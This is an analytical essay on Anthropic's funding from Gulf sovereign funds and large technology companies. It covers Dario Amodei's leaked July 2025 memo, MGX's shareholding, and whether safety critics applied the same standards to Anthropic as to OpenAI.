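# Anthropic's Gulf and Big-Technology Investors, and Whether Safety Critics Judged Them as They Judged OpenAI's

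## Anthropic, its investors and the dispute about them

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco. It makes Claude, a family of large language models, which are programs that learn patterns from large amounts of text and can then answer questions, write prose and code, and carry out tasks. Its competitors include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, according to Quartz. In November 2026 Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time, in the biggest stock offering ever, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company* (2026).

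Until then the company had raised its capital privately, and people worried about the dangers of AI have argued over its sources. They object mostly to two groups of investors: funds belonging to Gulf states, chiefly the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Qatar, and large technology companies, chiefly Amazon and Google. The argument intensified in July 2025, when a leaked message to staff (the memo) showed that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had decided to seek Gulf investment. OpenAI has also taken money from large technology companies and from the Gulf, so part of the dispute is whether these critics judged both companies by the same standards.

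### Safety as a stated purpose

Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. Dario Amodei had been OpenAI's vice-president of research, and his sister Daniela its vice-president of safety and policy. At least nine other OpenAI employees joined them, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021). Built In's *Anthropic* reports that the founders left because they doubted OpenAI's commitment to safety. Tech Brew's *Ex-OpenAI employees create Anthropic, an AI safety and research startup* (2021) noted that OpenAI was doing safety work at the time, including human review and a system for monitoring how customers used its models.

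Anthropic's need for money follows from its founders' reasoning about safety. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) starts from the claim that AI systems improve predictably as developers train them with more compute, meaning the chips and data centres used to train and run models. Nobody yet knows how to make very powerful systems behave well, and the company held that studying this problem requires the most capable models. Some dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability. Some safety techniques, such as "debate", in which AI systems argue against each other so that a judge can catch errors, work only on large models. And if large models turn out to be very dangerous, convincing evidence of this will probably have to come from large models.

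The essay conceded that safety-minded research at the frontier can speed up the release of dangerous technology. Much of the later dispute about investors goes back to this point. People who accept the essay's argument will think a safety company can't do its job without vast funds, while those who think smaller models would serve for most safety research will ask why the company needed to raise so much.

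Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of for-profit company. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* provisions, its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a specific public benefit named in its charter. In 2021 Anthropic named the responsible development of advanced AI for "the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", according to charter documents that the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) examined. The current wording, in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), is "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

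This duty leaves directors wide discretion. They meet it by making an informed and disinterested decision, unless no person of sound judgment would approve that decision. They may turn down profitable investment for the sake of the mission, or accept it. Only shareholders can sue over the duty, even though the public is supposed to benefit from it. Those suing must together hold at least 2% of the shares or, once the company is on a stock exchange, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. At Anthropic's last private valuation, 2% was worth about $19 billion, so the listing made such a lawsuit possible for many more shareholders.

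### Why a frontier lab needs so much capital

Compute is the largest cost for a frontier lab, a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to *The finances of AI*, a data collection by the research group Epoch AI. According to the group, Anthropic's compute spending was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

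Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic had total expenses of about $9.7 billion in 2025, more than twice its revenue of about $4.5 billion. Compute made up about 70% of expenses, with about $4.1 billion going to research and training and $2.7 billion to running the models for customers. These figures rest on press reports of the company's year-end projections, not on final accounts. The cost of training one finished model is a poor guide to total spending, because Epoch AI found, when it compared several developers, that the final training run uses only a minority of research compute. Most of the rest goes to experiments, including many that never lead to a product.

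A lab needs more capital because it has to reserve chips and data centres years before it knows how much its customers will buy. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, contrasted the company's fixed bills with its customers' freedom to leave at any time. Some of its commitments run to 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reported that Anthropic also plans to set up its own data centres. These require money long before they earn any.

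### How the money comes in

A share is a unit of ownership in a company. It usually gives the holder a claim on the company's value and a vote on directors and certain other matters. Companies can also issue shares without votes, and the shares that Amazon and Google hold in Anthropic generally have none.

A company's valuation is its share price multiplied by its number of shares. It measures what investors think the company is worth, not how much cash it has. Anthropic's offering price of $83 a share implied a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. By the end of the first day of trading, the price had risen 17%, which raised the valuation to just below $1.8 trillion, according to CNA's *GIC, one of Anthropic’s largest investors, to stay invested beyond IPO* (2026). That rise brought Anthropic no money, because the company receives cash only when it sells new shares, borrows, or charges customers.

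Before the listing, Anthropic sold new shares in private funding rounds, named Series A to Series H. In each round, one or more lead investors agree a price with the company, and others buy at that price. Lead investors sometimes get more than shares, as when the venture capital firm Spark Capital gained representation on Anthropic's board after leading the Series C round, according to KSL's *Factbox-From Amazon to Google, the deep-pocketed investors in Anthropic*. Because the company decides who may buy in a private round, critics can fairly hold it responsible for those investors, but not for those who buy its shares on a stock exchange, where anyone with a brokerage account can do so.

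Anthropic has also raised money through convertible notes, which are loans that can be turned into shares on agreed terms. The lender has some protection if the company does badly, because creditors are paid before shareholders, and can share in the gains if it does well. Amazon held part of its investment in this form, according to Fortune (2026). As Anthropic's shares rose in value, so did the notes, and the company had to record the increase as a loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, pointed out that this paper loss hid the company's positive cash flow in the first half of 2026.

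In its deals with cloud companies, Anthropic both receives investment and rents computing power. Amazon, for instance, invests in Anthropic, which has promised to spend heavily on Amazon's cloud services over ten years, so some of Amazon's money may return to it. The newsletter writer Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, reported from the share-sale documents that Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft minimum sums whether or not it uses the capacity, though it pays only as they deliver it.

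The last route is a public listing, in which a company sells shares that then trade on an exchange to outside investors. US law requires the company first to file a prospectus, a detailed account of its finances, risks and ownership, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the market regulator. Much of what outsiders know about Anthropic's investors dates from its prospectus. Anthropic also raised more money from suppliers and rivals through a private sale of non-voting shares alongside the listing. Anthropic (2026) named seven buyers: the chip companies AMD, Broadcom, Micron and Nvidia, an arm of the chipmaker TSMC, and Google and Microsoft.

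### Timeline

- **2021:** Dario and Daniela Amodei and five other co-founders start Anthropic after leaving OpenAI.
- **28 May 2021:** Anthropic announces its Series A round, with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, as lead investor.
- **April 2022:** Anthropic announces its Series B round, with Sam Bankman-Fried, head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, as lead investor.
- **May 2023:** Spark Capital leads Series C.
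- **September 2023:** Amazon announces its first investment.
- **2024:** Anthropic refuses Saudi money on national security grounds, according to Futurism's *So Much for Ethical AI*.
- **20 July 2025:** Dario Amodei sends staff the memo on seeking investment from the UAE and Qatar.
- **September 2025:** Anthropic closes Series F, with Qatar's state fund among the buyers.
- **Late 2025:** Microsoft and Nvidia commit money.
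- **February 2026:** Singapore's state fund and the investment firm Coatue lead Series G, and an Abu Dhabi state-backed company takes part.
- **April 2026:** Amazon and Google each agree to invest more.
- **28 May 2026:** Anthropic announces Series H, its last private round before the listing.
- **1 June 2026:** Anthropic submits a confidential draft of its prospectus to the SEC.
- **26 October 2026:** Anthropic files the prospectus publicly.
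- **18 November 2026:** Anthropic sets the price of its shares.
- **19 November 2026:** The shares begin trading on the Nasdaq exchange.

### Two groups of investors, two worries

When Anthropic announced its first funding round, Dario Amodei welcomed investors "that support us in this mission". Most of the investors named in the announcement were wealthy individuals. Later rounds were far too large for them to fund, so the company turned to institutions that had their own aims.

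Some of these are sovereign wealth funds, which are state-owned investment funds such as the Qatar Investment Authority (QIA). MGX, the Abu Dhabi company in the timeline, is a state-backed AI investor. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the UAE's national security adviser. Hereditary rulers govern both Qatar and the UAE. Critics fear that Anthropic's success will make those rulers richer and might in time give them some influence over a powerful technology. Amodei had encouraged this criticism by arguing that democracies need to set the terms on which powerful AI arrives. The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* presented that argument alongside the memo.

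If state ownership alone made an investor objectionable, Singapore's fund, GIC, would be as much of a problem as Qatar's QIA. Singapore holds elections, though one party has governed it since independence. Anyone who objects to Gulf money but not to GIC's has to explain what makes them different.

The fear about the technology companies is that they could gain commercial control over Anthropic. Google owns part of Anthropic, supplies it with chips and data centres, and competes with it. Anthropic calls Amazon its "primary cloud provider and training partner". Such a supplier may not need a vote to get its way, because the lab cannot easily train its next model without it. Funding terms can also push a lab to grow. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, according to the filing, Google can make part of its promised money depend on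 revenue targets. Safety-minded people dislike that sort of pressure because a sales target gives a lab a reason to release a model early. However, Anthropic offers Claude through all three of the largest cloud companies, and having several suppliers makes it harder for any one of them to pressure the lab.

### The safety critics

Most people who raise these objections are safety critics, meaning researchers, writers and organisations who judge AI companies by how they handle severe risks from advanced AI. They do not form a single organisation or share a common position.

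Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, read the prospectus closely and gave it a mixed verdict. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was playing down both the danger of its technology and its own willingness to pay for safety, and described the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees generally elect most of the company's directors, as better suited to good governance than to AI safety. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the discussion forum of the effective altruism movement (people who try to work out how to do the most good), is much harsher. It contends that Anthropic's leaders let early investors and staff believe the company would not push the frontier, and then did so. It advises employees to treat Anthropic as a normal frontier lab in a race.

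Private impressions are hard to check, but there is some public evidence of early restraint. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it had trained the first Claude in spring 2022 and put safety research ahead of releasing it. It also said that it generally did not publish its capabilities work, to avoid speeding up AI progress.

In *Anthropic*, a set of notes on the same 2023 essay, the independent researcher Andy Matuschak complained that the essay did not discuss the incentives of founders, employees or funders, all of whom would have strong reasons to accelerate. Matuschak thought that a company that expects to resist such pressure owes its readers an explanation of how it will do so.

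Safety critics disagree with one another, so one critic's attack on OpenAI and another's silence about Anthropic are weak evidence of a double standard. Showing one requires comparing how the same person or organisation responded to deals that are alike in the ways that matter.

### Need, power and equal standards

Anthropic and its critics disagree on three questions. The first is whether Anthropic could have stayed at the frontier without Gulf money, given how much other investors were willing to invest. If it could have, the main excuse for the compromise no longer holds, though Gulf money might still have come sooner or on better terms.

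The question about power is whether an investor without votes can still influence what the company does. It could do so through contracts, the company's dependence on it as a supplier, or the company's hope of further investment, and these may work differently for a cloud company and a state fund.

Safety critics applied equal standards if those who objected to OpenAI's funding made the same objections when Anthropic took similar money. A milder response to Anthropic would be fair if its deals were different, for instance if it sold shares while OpenAI agreed to build data centres in an investor's country. It would be harder to defend if critics were milder only because they trusted Anthropic's leaders more.

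## The July 2025 memo and the company's case for Gulf money

### What Anthropic refused in 2024

The Saudi money that Anthropic turned down in 2024 would have gone to FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, not to Anthropic. FTX had paid $500 million for about 8% of Anthropic before going bankrupt. By early 2024 the shares were worth more than $1 billion, and FTX was selling them to repay its customers, according to PYMNTS's *FTX’s Stake in Anthropic Draws Sovereign Wealth Fund Investors*. That March, CNBC reported from anonymous sources that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi buyers, with its executives citing national security. Anthropic's founders could reject a buyer but were not running the sale, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rival Anthropic seeks new investors*.

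Anthropic did not rule out all sovereign wealth funds. Mubadala, owned by the government of Abu Dhabi, was still a possible buyer of FTX's stake in Anthropic, according to The Block, a cryptocurrency news site. *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment* (Kurko, 2025) reported that a UAE investment firm later bought part of that stake, though it mistakenly described it as Anthropic's stake in FTX.

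One possible reason national security would rule out Riyadh but not Abu Dhabi is their different ties to China. Nover reported at the time, in *Oil money meets AI*, that G42, a large Emirati technology firm, had recently cut its ties with China, which put it in a better position to work with American AI companies. Alexa Parks of the Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, told Nover that no Saudi firm had yet had to make that choice. Parks expected Riyadh to keep pursuing both Chinese and Western technology until it had to choose. Nover did not offer the difference over China as Anthropic's reason.

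The memo therefore changed less than some of its critics suggested. Kurko called it an about-face, and Tangermann, in Futurism, called it a major reversal. The technology analyst Evans (2025) wrote that Amodei had previously ruled out money from Gulf monarchies on human rights grounds. But the 2024 reports give national security as the reason, and they mention no ban on the UAE or Qatar, the two countries Amodei named in the memo. If Evans were right, Anthropic would have more to explain, because a refusal on human rights grounds would apply to every Gulf monarchy.

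Anthropic's part in the transaction did change. In 2024 it was vetting buyers for someone else's shares, but in 2025 it set out to sell new shares to Gulf states, which brings in cash and starts a relationship that both sides may want to continue. Amodei later defended shareholdings as a safe kind of tie, which is hard to reconcile with executives' view in 2024 that a Saudi shareholding was a national security problem. Either the executives thought Saudi Arabia was a special case, or the company had become less worried about shareholdings.

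### The argument for taking the money

Amodei sent the memo over Slack, and WIRED obtained it. Most later accounts take their quotations from WIRED, so they do not independently confirm one another.

The argument starts from the amount of capital in the Middle East, which Amodei put at "easily $100B or more". Anthropic could hope for only part of that. In March 2025 investors had valued the company at $61.5 billion, in a round that raised $3.5 billion, according to The American Bazaar. Its next round, as first reported, was for up to $5 billion, and the QIA was in talks to join, according to Verdict.

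Amodei then wrote that without this money, it would be "substantially harder" for Anthropic to stay at the frontier, among the leading labs. Even if that was true, Anthropic could have stayed there without Gulf money. Amodei was writing to employees, who knew that the company's founders valued being at the frontier because they believed much safety research requires the most capable models. The memo gives readers who doubt that belief little reason to think Anthropic should accept the money.

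Amodei also argued that competitors had already gained an advantage from the Gulf, in a "race to the bottom" where companies got ahead by tying themselves ever more closely to the region. *Anthropic to Seek Gulf state Investments* (Oladimeji, 2025) quotes him as writing that other companies' "median position" seemed to be that they could run their largest training runs, at five gigawatts, in the UAE or Saudi Arabia. Five gigawatts is roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors.

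There was public evidence for part of this. According to Kurko, Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Nvidia's Jensen Huang went to the Gulf when President Trump toured it in May 2025, but Anthropic was absent. OpenAI announced that month that it would help build a large data centre in Abu Dhabi. Humain, an AI company owned by the Saudi government, announced that it was buying 18,000 advanced Nvidia chips and also made deals with the chipmaker AMD and with Amazon's cloud business, Anthropic's main supplier of compute. Muppidi reported in *OpenAI Has Discussed Raising Money From Saudi Arabia, Indian Investors* that OpenAI has also talked to Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund about raising money. These deals show that competitors were moving into the Gulf, but they do not establish the "median position" that Amodei attributed to them, because a company can build a data centre in a country without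 planning to train its largest models there.

In his best-known line, Amodei responds to the moral objection by writing that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" is a hard principle to run a business on. He is right if the principle is taken literally, because any company with many customers, suppliers and shareholders will make some bad people richer. But critics can accept this and still hold that Anthropic should not seek money from authoritarian governments. Amodei needs the rest of his case to answer that narrower objection.

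### Why Amodei treated shares and data centres differently

Amodei still objected to building AI infrastructure in the Gulf. He thought it dangerous to hand authoritarian governments the AI supply chain, meaning chips and compute. He wrote that AI would probably become the most powerful technology in the world, and that such governments could use it to gain "military dominance" or leverage over democracies. But he was willing to accept a "narrowly scoped, purely financial investment".

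A financial stake differs from an infrastructure deal. With a financial stake, an investor pays for shares and gets no agreement about where the company builds compute or who may use it. In an infrastructure deal, the company agrees to build or run data centres in the investor's country.

The difference matters most if the company and the government come into conflict. A government with a data centre on its soil controls the land, the electricity supply and the police. It can shut the site down, demand computing time for its army or security services, or seize the chips. It may be able to copy any models stored there. A company that trains its largest models at the site can't quickly move that work elsewhere. A small block of shares with no side agreement gives a government none of these powers. The government can sell the shares, which takes no cash or chips from the company, or decline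 to buy more.

OpenAI's Abu Dhabi plan is an infrastructure deal, the more dangerous kind by Amodei's reasoning. But OpenAI also has Gulf shareholders. MGX owns stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's xAI, according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026). The distinction therefore gives critics a reason to treat the Abu Dhabi data centre more harshly than Anthropic's share sales, but not to treat MGX's stake in OpenAI more harshly than its stake in Anthropic.

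Stargate is OpenAI's $500 billion project to build data centres in the United States. A state-owned investment group from the UAE is backing it, according to Kurko, so Gulf money is paying directly for compute. But because the data centres are in the United States, the Emirati government can't seize them or switch them off. If control of the hardware is what matters, this part of OpenAI's funding is closer to a financial stake than to the Abu Dhabi plan.

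Amodei also wanted to sell Claude in the region. He called this "pure positive", provided that Anthropic built no data centres there and enforced its acceptable use policy, which sets out what customers may do with its models. The benefits he listed included better health and economic development. Customers reach Claude over the internet, so Anthropic can cut off those who break the rules, but it would have no such control over chips in a data centre that a foreign government could enter.

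How much protection this gives depends on enforcement, because some likely customers are close to the state. The Intercept's *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* (2026) reported that a June 2026 review of internet address records indicated that MGX and G42 had both set up their systems so that staff could use Anthropic's tools. Sheikh Tahnoon chairs both companies. The records can't show what anyone uses Claude for, or whether anyone has broken Anthropic's rules.

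### What Amodei conceded

Amodei accepted that the investment would enrich "dictators" and called this a "real downside". He did not claim that their gains would be small, and they may not have been. MGX bought shares in February 2026 and again in May, when the round valued Anthropic at $965 billion, according to The Intercept. Zawya's *Qatar’s QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round* reported that Qatar's fund also joined the May round. The offering price in November valued the company at more than 50% above its May valuation.

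His concession about influence is more awkward for his argument. He wrote that an implicit promise to invest in later rounds could give the Gulf investors "some soft power" and make it harder for Anthropic to resist their requests. Investors can have this kind of influence without a vote, board seat or contract. A fund that bought shares in one round is an obvious candidate to buy in the next, and both sides know it can decline. Managers counting on its money have a reason not to annoy it, even if it never makes a threat.

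Amodei also worried that Anthropic might not get the largest sums without agreeing to other demands. He had drawn a clear distinction between money and infrastructure, which is sound, but Anthropic could find it harder to maintain in a real negotiation. A fund could buy shares this year with no conditions, then ask for a data centre next year, when the company needs a larger investment.

Amodei was less open to criticism from outside the company. He expected accusations of hypocrisy, called them a "comms headache", and wrote that the people who made them were "very stupid" and understood the real issues poorly. Those remarks don't answer the accusation. His better answer was that a company can support a rule for everyone without being the only one to follow it.

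### The plan to hold firm

Amodei's remedy was to find out how much money Anthropic could get without agreeing to further demands, and then to "hold firm if they ask". Anthropic could then accept money that came without conditions and turn down the rest, rather than assume in advance that every Gulf investor would ask for more.

The plan conflicts with the reason for seeking the money. If Anthropic badly needs Gulf capital to stay at the frontier, it will struggle to refuse an investor who asks for something in return. If it can refuse easily, it probably has good alternatives and needs the money less than Amodei suggested. The two are compatible only if Gulf money would help a lot but the company could manage without it. Amodei's phrase "substantially harder" fits that case, as does his worry that the company might have to settle for less than the largest possible sum.

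A company can hold firm more easily if it sets limits before anyone asks it to cross them. Anthropic could, for example, cap the share of each funding round that it sells to any one government. Amodei did tell staff about one limit, that the company would not build data centres in the region. Anthropic could easily have dropped that promise while it was private, but the leak probably made it harder to break.

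Anthropic has been more guarded when journalists have asked about its investors. When The Intercept examined MGX's shareholding in June 2026 and quoted the memo, the company declined to comment. The month before, Anthropic had published a policy paper arguing that democracies must lead in AI and warning about authoritarian governments, above all China's. The Intercept noted that the paper didn't mention Abu Dhabi's shareholding. To understand the company's reasons, outsiders have to rely heavily on what Amodei told his staff. He said the decision had downsides but was "the right one overall".

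### The collective-action argument

Amodei answered the charge of hypocrisy by arguing that it is consistent for a company to seek a rule that binds everyone and, if the rule fails, reluctantly do what its competitors are doing. By the same reasoning, a politician who wants a cap on campaign spending can keep raising money while there is no cap, because stopping alone would lose the election and leave the system unchanged.

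The same reasoning applies to AI labs. Suppose every lab would prefer that none of them took Gulf money. If they all refuse it, they all have less to spend, but none falls behind the others, and Gulf rulers get no share in the technology. If only one lab refuses, the funds can invest in its competitors, so that lab falls behind and the rulers still profit from AI. MGX, for example, has stakes in three competing labs. If Anthropic had turned MGX away, Abu Dhabi would still have owned part of OpenAI and part of xAI.

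Amodei wrote that the attempt to prevent this race had failed "at the collective level", and that Anthropic was now "stuck with it as an individual company". Tangermann read this as accusing the United States of failing. But in Oladimeji's quotation, Amodei says "we" failed, which at least includes Anthropic. That reading suits the argument better, since a company can't use the failure of a common rule as an excuse if it never sought one.

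The Biden administration's Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion had placed detailed export controls on American chips. President Trump rescinded it in May 2025, on the day he landed in Riyadh, according to Phenomenal World's *Nvidia in the Gulf* (2026). American companies were then freer to build large data centres in the Gulf, and a lab that stayed out could expect its competitors to gain compute it lacked.

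The framework controlled chips, however, not the sale of shares, so Amodei's argument differs a little from the campaign-spending example. Anthropic still intended to keep its data centres out of the region, so it was not proposing to do what the failed rule would have restricted. Instead, it proposed to recover "some of that disadvantage while remaining less objectionable" by taking Gulf money. Evans summarised the memo as saying that Amodei had to keep up in a race for capital. This is accurate, but it leaves out that Amodei meant to stop short of what he believed his competitors were doing.

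Someone who shares Amodei's assumptions could also argue that if Anthropic refused Gulf money and fell behind as a result, the labs left at the frontier would be the ones most willing to build in the Gulf. Gulf governments could then end up with more control over AI hardware than if Anthropic had sold them some shares. Anthropic would also have less money for safety research on the most capable models, and less influence over how other labs and governments handle AI's risks. On this view, selling a small stake to a fund that can buy into competing labs anyway is a modest concession for keeping a safety-minded company at the frontier.

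## The charge that Gulf money contradicts the company's stand against authoritarian power

In June 2026, The Intercept published a detailed case against MGX, an Emirati investor that had recently bought Anthropic shares for the second time that year. The article contrasted Anthropic's warnings about authoritarian AI with the record of Abu Dhabi's government, and concluded that Anthropic was probably as "ethically flexible" as its competitors. The evidence concerns Abu Dhabi, so it counts against MGX but not against Qatar's QIA.

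### Abu Dhabi's record and the chair of MGX

The UAE bans political parties, and its people have no free press, open elections or right to assemble, according to The Intercept. Political dissidents face torture, and anyone whose speech causes "damage to national unity" risks life in prison or the death penalty. The US government, an Anthropic customer, describes the country in similar terms. The State Department's human rights report for 2024 cites credible reports of disappearances, arbitrary detention and repression of people living abroad. The American organisation Freedom House gives the UAE 18 out of 100 for political rights and civil liberties.

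MGX is also close to the part of the state that conducts surveillance. G42 and Mubadala launched it in 2024, according to Semafor. The Intercept, citing news reports and academic research, linked MGX's chair, the national security adviser Sheikh Tahnoon, to campaigns to hack the phones of dissidents and human rights advocates. In 2020 Bill Marczak, a researcher at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, placed Tahnoon at the centre of many hacking and surveillance operations.

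One of the episodes involved AI. In 2019 the New York Times reported that the Emirati government was secretly using the messaging app ToTok for surveillance. Marczak traced the app to Tahnoon through G42. An engineer who had worked at G42 later told WIRED that AI analysed all the app's voice, video and text chats for what the government considered suspicious activity.

The Intercept relied on other people's investigations here, and the claim about AI comes from a single engineer. G42 declined to comment and MGX did not reply. But the accounts of a newspaper, a magazine and a university researcher broadly agree, and what they described resembles something Amodei says he fears. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, he wrote that powerful AI might read all the world's electronic communications, list everyone who disagrees with a government and detect disloyalty before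 it spreads. If the engineer was right, ToTok was a much cruder version of this. Critics can therefore point out that Anthropic sold shares to a fund whose chair has been linked to the kind of abuse its chief executive warns about, which is a stronger objection than that some unpleasant people will profit from the company.

The Intercept also interviewed Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah who studies the security implications of AI. Tokson put the UAE alongside China "at the forefront of AI-based authoritarian surveillance". He generally agrees with Anthropic that the United States should restrict chip exports to China, but he doubts the company's motives. He thinks AI companies present their success as a matter of national security so that Washington will regulate them lightly. He took Abu Dhabi's stake as a sign that Anthropic's case against authoritarianism was more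 "a cynical policy position" than a sincere passion for democracy.

The part about regulation fits Anthropic poorly. Days after the article appeared, Amodei called in *Policy on the AI Exponential* for compulsory outside testing of the most powerful models, and for the government to have the power to block those that pose unacceptable risks. A company seeking only light regulation would probably not ask for that. Tokson's other point, that a company sincerely opposed to authoritarian governments would not let one own part of it, is harder to dismiss. Whether he is right depends on why Anthropic believes it is dangerous for such governments to have AI.

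### What Anthropic has said the danger is

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Amodei argued that democracies should have the upper hand when powerful AI arrives, because authoritarian states might otherwise overpower them and might use AI to abuse their own people. He proposed an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would secure the AI supply chain and scale up quickly. The coalition would also block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment, but he did not propose restricting who could buy shares.

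But another part of the strategy makes the share sales look awkward. The coalition would offer the benefits of AI to more and more countries in exchange for their support in promoting democracy. Amodei compared this to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology. A share in the profits of a leading AI company is also a benefit of AI, and MGX bought one with no known promise of political reform. Someone who took the 2024 proposal seriously could complain that Anthropic accepted cash for a benefit that democracies were supposed to trade for help in promoting democracy.

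The January 2026 essay is more specific about who might misuse AI to seize or hold power. Amodei ranked the Chinese Communist Party as the most severe threat, followed by democracies that are competitive in AI, "non-democratic countries with large datacenters", and finally AI companies themselves. The third description fits the UAE, though he did not name it. He considered such countries less dangerous than China because most have no company that can build a frontier model. But their governments could seize the data centres on their soil and run powerful AI for their own ends, an ability that a small shareholding does not give them.

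In a footnote, Amodei wrote that there were some arguments for building large data centres in such countries, since they could help democracies compete with China. He thought the centres posed little risk unless they were very large, but on balance he advised caution about building very large ones where the rule of law is weak. The memo had sounded stricter, although its example was a five-gigawatt training site, which is very large. By the footnote's reasoning, Anthropic could build a smaller data centre in the Gulf without contradicting Amodei's public statements, but doing so would go against what he told his staff.

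Anthropic's *2028* (2026), the policy paper that The Intercept criticised, describes two possible futures. In one, American AI is 12 to 24 months ahead of China's. In the other, Chinese labs have almost caught up, and authoritarian governments shape the rules for AI. Anthropic most fears automated repression. Rulers have always needed people to carry out surveillance and enforce orders, and AI might remove that limit. The company regards compute as the most important ingredient in frontier AI, and wants the United States to stop Chinese labs from smuggling American chips or renting them in data centres abroad.

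Anthropic treats capital very differently from chips in this paper. It counts a "colossal capital advantage" among American labs' strengths and says Chinese labs lack the money to buy the compute they need. On that reasoning, Emirati investment in an American lab adds to the democracies' lead, but Anthropic does not consider what the investor gets in return.

The company also wrote in the paper that it was concerned about "any powerful authoritarian political systems with access to frontier AI systems". Being a customer gives a government access to a model, while owning shares does not. The network records described in The Intercept's article suggest that MGX and G42 can both use Claude. If Anthropic meant its concern about access literally, it has more to explain about its Emirati customers than about its Emirati shareholder.

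A rule from September 2025 raises the same problem. Anthropic already refused to serve certain regions, including China, but Chinese companies were getting around this through subsidiaries elsewhere. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bars companies from using Claude, wherever they operate, if their ownership puts them under the control of an unsupported region, for instance because firms based there own more than half of them.

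Anthropic explained that authoritarian governments can legally compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, whatever the companies' leaders want. As customers, those companies might use Claude to build military tools or copy it by distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. The rule covers Anthropic's customers but not its shareholders.

MGX's shareholding looks fairly harmless by the reasoning behind the rule, which is that ownership matters when it brings control. MGX owns far less than half of Anthropic, and even The Intercept thought that its stake was probably small and its influence limited. G42 is harder to defend as a customer. Its chairman is the UAE's national security adviser, so the government hardly needs a law to make the company cooperate with the country's security services. If Anthropic worries about customers that cannot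 refuse a government's requests, that worry should extend to G42.

### Breaking its own principle

The charge of hypocrisy usually combines three accusations: that Anthropic breaks its own principle, that it is silent about its investors, and that the principle is really about China. These need to be judged separately because one could be true without the others.

Selling a small stake to an authoritarian government plainly breaks Anthropic's principle if the principle is that such governments must not profit from AI, but not if it is only that they must not control powerful AI. Anthropic has not committed itself to the rule against profit in its public statements on authoritarian AI, and Amodei rejected something close to it in the memo.

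Tangermann judged the company by a different standard, the "constitution" Anthropic uses to train Claude, which draws on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Tangermann thought this fit poorly with taking money from dictators. It may, but the constitution governs how Claude behaves, and a company can teach a model to respect human rights without having promised to apply them to its shareholders. Critics can argue that Anthropic should have made that promise, but they would then be accusing it of weak principles rather than hypocrisy.

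Profit and control overlap, however, because profits can buy chips. MGX was aiming for more than $100 billion in assets, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026). Its earnings from Anthropic go to a fund created to invest in AI, and could help pay for the kind of data centre that Amodei warns about. Abu Dhabi was rich before it owned any of Anthropic, so the extra money may change little. Even so, this possible use of the profits is the best reason to think that share ownership contributes to the danger Amodei described, and he left it out of his ranking.

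Amodei's admission in the memo that investors could gain some "soft power" over the company might matter more. If Abu Dhabi could use that power to change what Anthropic builds or whom it serves, an authoritarian government would be setting some of the terms for powerful AI, which would violate even the narrow version of the principle.

### Silence about its investors

Anthropic has not concealed Abu Dhabi's stake, though The Intercept wrote that it is "seldom publicly acknowledged". The company named MGX when it announced its February 2026 round, in which MGX was a co-lead investor, according to Bloomberg. MGX itself publicised its part in the May round, saying on social media that it was excited to keep supporting Anthropic's safety research, compute expansion and products, as The National (2026) reported.

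Anthropic has been much less willing to explain in public why it considers the investment acceptable. Amodei published his ranking of threats in January 2026, when Qatar's fund already owned shares and MGX was about to buy some. The company's policy paper of 14 May names no Gulf state or investor. Two weeks later, the company announced the round in which MGX bought more shares. The section of Amodei's June essay on how democracies should deal with authoritarian states does not mention the Gulf investors either.

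Anthropic was advising the American government on how to treat authoritarian regimes while an authoritarian government owned part of it. A paper about Chinese access to chips need not list the company's shareholders, but readers would want to know about this one, just as they would want to know who paid for a drug trial. Amodei has been open about an awkward interest before. In January he listed AI companies among the threats and said it was "somewhat awkward" for the head of one to say so. He could have added a sentence about his investors. The charge of silence is mostly fair if it means that Anthropic has not publicly defended its decision.

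### Whether the principle is really about China

According to The Intercept, Anthropic's opposition to authoritarianism does not seem to extend to the Middle East. Anthropic's policy paper partly answers this criticism by explaining that the company focuses on the Chinese Communist Party because no other regime is as able to use frontier AI to entrench authoritarian rule. China is also the only country besides the United States with well-funded, highly talented labs trying to reach the frontier. The UAE could be just as repressive and still deserve less attention in a paper about who will lead in AI.

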